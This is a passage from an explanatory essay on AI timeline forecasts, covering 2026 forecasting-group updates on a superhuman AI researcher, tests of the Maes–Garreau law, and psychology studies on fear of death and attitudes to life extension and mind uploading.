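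Researchers have done better with narrow milestones, though not consistently. In 2016 they expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and it was doing so by 2023. They expected it to prove publishable theorems routinely, without help, in about 2060, which now looks decades too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded many of the milestones in 2023, found that other forecasts had been too early. For instance, researchers expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022, but the magazine judged that it did not.

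Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, had explained why experts might be poor at predicting human-level AI. People develop good judgement when they make similar decisions often and soon learn whether they were right, and forecasters of human-level AI have neither advantage. They also argued that observers can often estimate how long a big but routine project will take, but nobody can predict when an insight will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, whose age suggested to them that a proof was probably not imminent.

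In a 2025 survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. This is compatible with forecasts that it will arrive soon if developers also find new methods, as they did with reasoning models.

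### The forecasts of November 2026

Small groups that forecast AI full time give much earlier dates. One of them, the AI Futures Project, revises its dates every few months. Early in 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought the group's dates forward slightly in August.

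Then METR published its estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November with a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

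They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their older model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| A straight line through recent gains in AI's choice of experiments | July or September 2027 |
| A trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| A trend in how much more productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

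The rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods rely heavily on data from one company. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed to anticipate a change in the trend. In August, its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of the acceleration that METR's figures imply for November. Keeping only the few runs that predicted this acceleration is reasonable if they did so for the right reasons, but Lifland and colleagues could not confidently identify where the model had gone wrong.

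Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, also brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down.

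Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small community whose premises remain hotly contested. One of them, Cotra, now at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but also that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers some contrary evidence by comparing forecasts based on benchmarks with OpenAI's records of its own research. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could finish 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than those forecasts required. This objection is relevant because the AI Futures Project's milestone concerns real research, but it is weaker for Anthropic, which has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

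These forecasts are at least easy to test, because 2027 is nearly here. But they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially. If governments or companies do, a missed date will be only weak evidence against the forecasts.

### The Maes–Garreau law

The survival critique implies that forecasters choose dates that would let them live to benefit. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that several of her male colleagues expected to upload their minds. For a 1993 talk, she collected public predictions of uploading and compared them with the year each forecaster would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every forecaster.

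Maes did not keep the data. In 2007 Kelly named the pattern after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had seen a similar hope in forecasts of other technologies. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, he reports that half of the singularity predictions he found in his own search fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100. That is poor support for a law about dates just before death, since the other half fell after the forecaster would have turned 100. He thought people find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone, so they place whatever they can imagine before that point, which is a milder explanation than a fear of dying.

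Some famous forecast dates seem to fit the law. Good turned 84 in the last year of the twentieth century. Vinge, who died in 2024, would have turned 86 in 2030, and Kurzweil will turn 81 in 2029. But all three were about fifty when they made these forecasts, and a forecast made at that age for thirty-odd years ahead falls near the end of an ordinary lifespan, whatever the forecaster hopes for. Kurzweil's other date, 2045, is too late to fit the law because he would be 97.

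A proper test of the law needs many forecasters of different ages. Armstrong and Sotala used 257 AI predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. For 55 predictions, the researchers could also estimate when the forecaster would die. They measured the gap between that year and the predicted one, which would always be zero if the law held exactly.

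Only 12 of the 55 gaps, or 22 percent, were within five years of zero, and Armstrong and Sotala rejected the law. They did not calculate how many would fall in that range by chance, but gaps spread evenly over fifty years would give about the same share. The data also don't support a looser version of the law, that people expect AI at some point before they die. Judged by their earliest predictions and an assumed lifespan of 80 years, only 19 of the 46 people in the collection expected AI in their lifetime.

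AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a later check on a revised version of the same data. If everyone expected to die at 80 and predicted that AI would arrive when they reached that age, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a 70-year-old a wait of ten, so age and predicted wait would have a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, or practically zero.

These results rule out the law as a general rule about forecasts of human-level AI, but a minority of forecasters could still be following it out of hope. If a tenth of the forecasters followed the law exactly, and 13 percent of the others chose dates near their expected death by chance, the total would again be 22 percent. The sample is small and includes several predictions by the same people. Its forecasts are also about human-level AI, which would not necessarily save anybody's life. AI Impacts thinks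 the law might still hold for predictions about uploading or the singularity, which are the ones Maes and Kelly had in mind.

Armstrong and Sotala found better support for a different suspicion, that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away. Such a date is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too distant to embarrass him during his career. About a third of the dated predictions lay 16 to 25 years ahead. They also concluded that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this conclusion to a misread spreadsheet column. The column apparently recorded how people had arrived at a prediction, not whether they were experts, and Kurzweil, Good and Moravec appeared in both groups. The mistake does not affect the test of the law, which did not use that column.

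When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54 percent of those by researchers working on general AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers and 13 percent of those by people outside AI and futurism. Researchers might expect general AI soon because they want their work to succeed, or they might have chosen the work because they expected it soon. The percentages are consistent with both explanations.

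AI Impacts suggests another check for wishful thinking, which is whether the people who expect AI to go well also expect it early. In November 2026 Kokotajlo, like Christiano, combined a very early date with a bleak outlook. According to Mother Jones, he wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry". A forecast for 2027 also falls decades before a young forecaster's likely death, so the Maes–Garreau law could not explain it.

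### Fear of death in experiments

Psychologists can test the motive more directly by reminding people of death and measuring whether their opinions change. Schloendorn (2005), in *Negative Data from the Psychological Frontline*, tried this online with 224 people, most of them probably psychology students. He asked 69 of them questions about death and 60 questions about happier subjects, such as their achievements, while the other 95 answered neither set. Everyone then read a letter asking for money to fight ageing and said how far they agreed with it and how much they would give. The questions made no significant difference (p > 0.3).

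This is weak evidence against an effect, because Schloendorn also failed to reproduce a standard result about reminders of death. His online method may have been too insensitive. Men were slightly more supportive than women, with average scores of 6.33 and 5.67, which fits what Maes had noticed about her colleagues.

The later paper *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension* (2018) did find an effect among less religious participants. Reminders of death made them more supportive of extending life indefinitely and less inclined to believe in an afterlife. Reading an essay that made indefinite life extension seem plausible had the same two effects. This fits the critics' idea that technology can take over the role of religion, at least for people who are not very religious.

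Research on uploading has had similar results. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), 1,007 people read a story about a scientist who uploads his mind and rated the morality of his action from 1 to 7. Average approval was 4.58 among people who did not believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among the unsure and 3.91 among believers. People who felt that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things approved slightly less (correlation −0.19).

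Laakasuo and colleagues built on earlier work linking approval of uploading to fear of death. Among 221 visitors to a Finnish library, each extra point on a seven-point scale of death anxiety was associated with about 0.15 points more approval. The link was no longer statistically significant after the analysis controlled for how easily people felt disgust. Neither study manipulated fear or belief, so something else about these people could explain the differences.

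Survey findings differ on how fear of death relates to interest in freezing the dead. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* reports a weak correlation of 0.21 between fear of death and openness to the idea, which means that fear accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in openness. Wanting more life was about as closely related to openness as fear was. A larger American survey found that fear was not a significant motive.

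The whole method is also in some doubt. An older analysis of 164 studies, which *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* cites, found that reminders of death had a moderate average effect on people's attitudes (r = 0.35). But Many Labs 4, in which 21 laboratories repeated one of the classic experiments with more than 2,000 people, found no effect. Averages of published studies can be too high because researchers tend not to publish experiments that find no effect.

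None of these studies measured belief in the singularity. Approving of life extension is different from expecting it, and the survival critique is about what people expect. A direct test would be to remind a randomly chosen half of the participants of death, then ask everyone to predict when the singularity will happen and when something equally remote that would save nobody's life will happen, such as a crewed landing on a moon of Jupiter. If fear of death biases forecasts, the reminded group should predict an earlier singularity than the other group but give about the same date for the landing.
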